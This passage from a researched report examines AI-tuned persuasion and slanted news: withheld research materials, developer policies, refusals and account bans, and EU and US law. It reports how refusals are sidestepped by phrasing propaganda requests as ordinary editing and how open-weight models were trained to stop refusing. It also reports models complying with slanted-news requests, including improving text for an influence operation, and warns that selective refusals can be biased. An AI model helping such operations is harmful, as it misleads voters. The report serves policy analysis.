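The untuned reply accounts for about 34 of the 42 points by which persuasiveness fell. Refinement mattered more for emotional engagement and sharing. This fits the researchers' view that the marginal risk lies "more in convenience than in new capability", because the system mainly offers a cheap substitute for testing messages on an audience. But we can't infer from these numbers how large either effect would be on people. Real supporters of Russia are unlikely to lose a third of their confidence in a claim after one short reply, and the refined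 system was tuned on the same 18 personas it was tested on.

Kronfeld and colleagues released their code, data and basic prompts. They withheld the refined prompts, the full list of techniques and their definitions, and the profiles of the simulated readers. They reason that convenience matters most when a system is ready to use.

Withholding the refined prompts gives less protection than it seems to. Each is written to counter a particular pro-Russian claim, so someone with another aim would need new ones anyway. By a rough count, one full run takes 525 calls to a small commercial model, which would deter a casual user but not a state contractor. The list of techniques is also easy to replace, because it draws on published lists, including the one behind the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

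The best reason for withholding anything is that someone with the reader profiles could write posts that sound like a particular person, and the researchers had not contacted the account holders. The simulated readers resembled the real people closely enough to reach 86% accuracy on a test of telling apart people whose posts took the same side.

The researchers also state that the system excludes deceptive tactics. But two of the three techniques that won the students' comparisons were fear mongering and card stacking (presenting only the evidence for one side). In automated checks, the refined replies were about as free of toxic language as replies written by trained staff of non-governmental organisations. Nobody checked whether individual replies were accurate. This is a more serious gap, because tuning for persuasion lowered accuracy in other experiments.

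### What other researchers release

Some researchers release persuasive systems publicly. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes software that prepares and delivers cases for American school and college debates. Five experienced coaches rated the quality of its arguments 4.32 out of 5 and that of human ones 3.65, though they saw only three of each. The researchers released the code, transcripts, audio and video, and encourage readers to run the system at home. They cite other people's worries about persuasive AI but don't discuss misuse of their own system in the main text. The risk of misuse is probably small, since debate judges look for things that most voters don't.

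| Work | What the researchers released | What the choice can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Dönmez and Falenska | Code and data | Nothing, but anyone can check the results |
| Roush and colleagues | Code and all outputs | Nothing, but anyone can check the results |
| Jose and colleagues | Prompts in the paper, training data on request | Casual reuse of ready-made preference pairs |
| Kronfeld and colleagues | Code, data and basic prompts, but no refined prompts, technique list or reader profiles | Immediate use of the tuned system, and imitation of the accounts it studied |

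Giving out data on request lets researchers ask who wants it and why, but it can't stop someone from making a substitute. Jose and colleagues printed the prompts they used to generate propaganda so that others could repeat the study, and those prompts work on models that anyone can download. A warning in an ethics section prevents even less, although it may lead other researchers to take more care with what they release.

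*Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) compares two types of language model as propaganda detectors and contains no restriction or warning. Its ethics section states that publication could raise "no ethical issues". That is hard to defend even if nobody uses a detector to adjust a text, because a wrong label can become a false accusation against a journalist, and a government could run a detector on its critics.

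Withholding a detector or its labels also prevents outsiders from measuring its mistakes, which differ across outlets and topics. For ordinary frame and technique detectors, the benefit of outside testing probably outweighs the small help that release gives propagandists. The case for restriction is stronger for profiles of real people and for models that score persuasion.

### Safeguards at the developer

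Companies that run their own models can set rules for users, train the models to refuse some requests, and ban accounts. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, is narrower and focuses on political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Neither policy clearly covers a news outlet that uses a model to slant true stories about taxes.

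Refusals have the same gap. The models that refused to help Jose and colleagues had been explicitly asked for propaganda. Someone could instead ask for a headline that stresses job losses, as an honest editor might.

The evidence on models from 2026 is mostly indirect, but it suggests that they often comply with requests for slanted news. GLM-5.2 wrote all 540 reframed articles in Liu's experiment. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued for political positions. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but it improved articles attributed to the Iranian operation's invented journalists. In these cases, its response seems to have depended more on the stated aim than on the text. These examples don't establish a refusal rate. Measuring one would require sending many models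 the same requests for slanted news, with and without a stated political purpose.

Stricter refusals could also create a slant, for example if a model helped one party's supporters improve their press releases but refused to help the other party's. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), a study of politically sensitive prompts, warns that inconsistent refusals can limit access to information, and that selective ones may reflect cultural or corporate biases.

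Companies ban accounts based on a stated or discovered pattern of behaviour, so bans can catch operators whose individual requests look harmless. OpenAI announced its first such bans in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which said that the company's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. OpenAI has published regular reports since then, which other investigators can use. But a banned operator can move to another company. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make this connection only because both companies had published details.

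People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so nobody can ban them from using it. The developer can forbid disinformation in the licence, as Meta does for Llama, but it can't see what people generate with their copies. Other people can also train the model to stop refusing requests, as they had with two of the Llama versions that Insikt Group linked to CopyCop. Developers' safeguards are therefore most effective against people who want the convenience of a hosted chatbot, including some state-backed operators.

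### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

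Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, the ban applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
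4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A truthful article is not automatically safe. The Commission's guidelines note that, in consumer law, the EU's highest court has treated accurate information as potentially misleading when its presentation distorts a decision. They also count damage to how people form opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment.

Even so, the ban would almost never apply to a slanted news story. It doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and the guidelines call for a narrow reading because the fines are high. The harm must be significant, and the main kinds are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A reader who comes to dislike a budget after reading about "heartless cutbacks" has suffered none of these. The ban would most plausibly apply to something like tuned health coverage that led people to abandon a treatment, and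 even then the authorities would have to link the technique to the harm.

Under the ban, the Commission also expects developers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid banned practices in their terms of use. It adds that watching for misuse should not turn into general monitoring of customers.

### Labels for AI-written news

Under a second, much more relevant rule in the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026, left it unchanged, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

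The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), also non-binding, give the most detailed account of the duty. Under them, "public interest" is broad and includes politics, health, the economy and culture. An AI-generated summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council needs a label, but a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user doesn't, because nobody has published it.

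Text is exempt if either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its publication, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. The Commission also wants the name and contact details of whoever is responsible to be easy to find.

The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. So a newspaper that lets a model keep rewriting approved headlines to attract more readers would probably have to label them, unless an editor checked each new version. This is one of the few places where the law might affect automated tuning of news.

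But the label only shows that AI produced the text. An editor can check the facts in a heavily slanted article, approve it and publish it without a label. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, doesn't change this. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

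The law applies more clearly to foreign propaganda sites, since the labelling duty covers publishers outside the EU who expect people in the EU to read their AI-written text. The CopyCop sites imitating French newspapers would be covered if they published today without real editors. Finding and fining anonymous operators would be harder. Social media platforms that only carry such text have no labelling duty under the Act.

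Developers must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, including text. Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. It is too early to know how well the marks will survive editing or copying.

### Political advertising

The EU's political advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry clear labels, and the public must be able to find out who paid for them (European Commission, *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*). The rules apply to advertisements shown in the EU wherever the sponsor is based (law firm Osborne Clarke, 2025).

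The definition covers messages by or for political actors and those designed to influence a vote or a law. It excludes political views and other content under editorial responsibility, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a summary of the deal EU lawmakers reached. So a newspaper can campaign for a party in its own news pages without triggering the regulation, but the regulation probably applies if the party pays for the same article.

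The table shows how the three EU rules would apply to a truthful but slanted AI-written article in four situations. The answers are interpretations, because the rules are new and courts have had little time to test them.

| Who publishes the article | Manipulation ban | AI label | Advertising rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper, after a proper editorial review | Very unlikely | Not required | Do not apply |
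| A news site, automatically | Very unlikely | Required | Apply only if it works as a political advertisement |
| A newspaper, after review, with payment from a party | Very unlikely | Not required | Probably apply |
| A covert foreign site aimed at EU readers | Only if significant harm is likely | Required without real review | May apply if the aim is to sway a vote |

### The United States

American law leaves newspaper articles almost entirely unregulated because the First Amendment protects editorial choices, including unfair ones. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. A law against slanted framing would face the same First Amendment objection, whether a person or a model chose the frame.

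Federal election law requires many paid political advertisements, including online ones, to show who paid for them. Its spending rules exempt news stories, commentary and editorials unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. As in Europe, whether the rules apply depends on who pays for the article or controls the outlet, rather than on how the article frames the facts.

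The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 comes closest to covering influence operations. People who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal must generally register and label the material they distribute. The Act could apply to an American contractor who ran a site like DC Weekly for Russia, even if every article on it were true. It is of little use against operators who stay abroad.

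US federal law has no counterpart to the EU's labelling duty for AI-written news. Many states have passed laws on AI in elections, but these mostly concern deceptive images, audio and video of candidates. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not the text.
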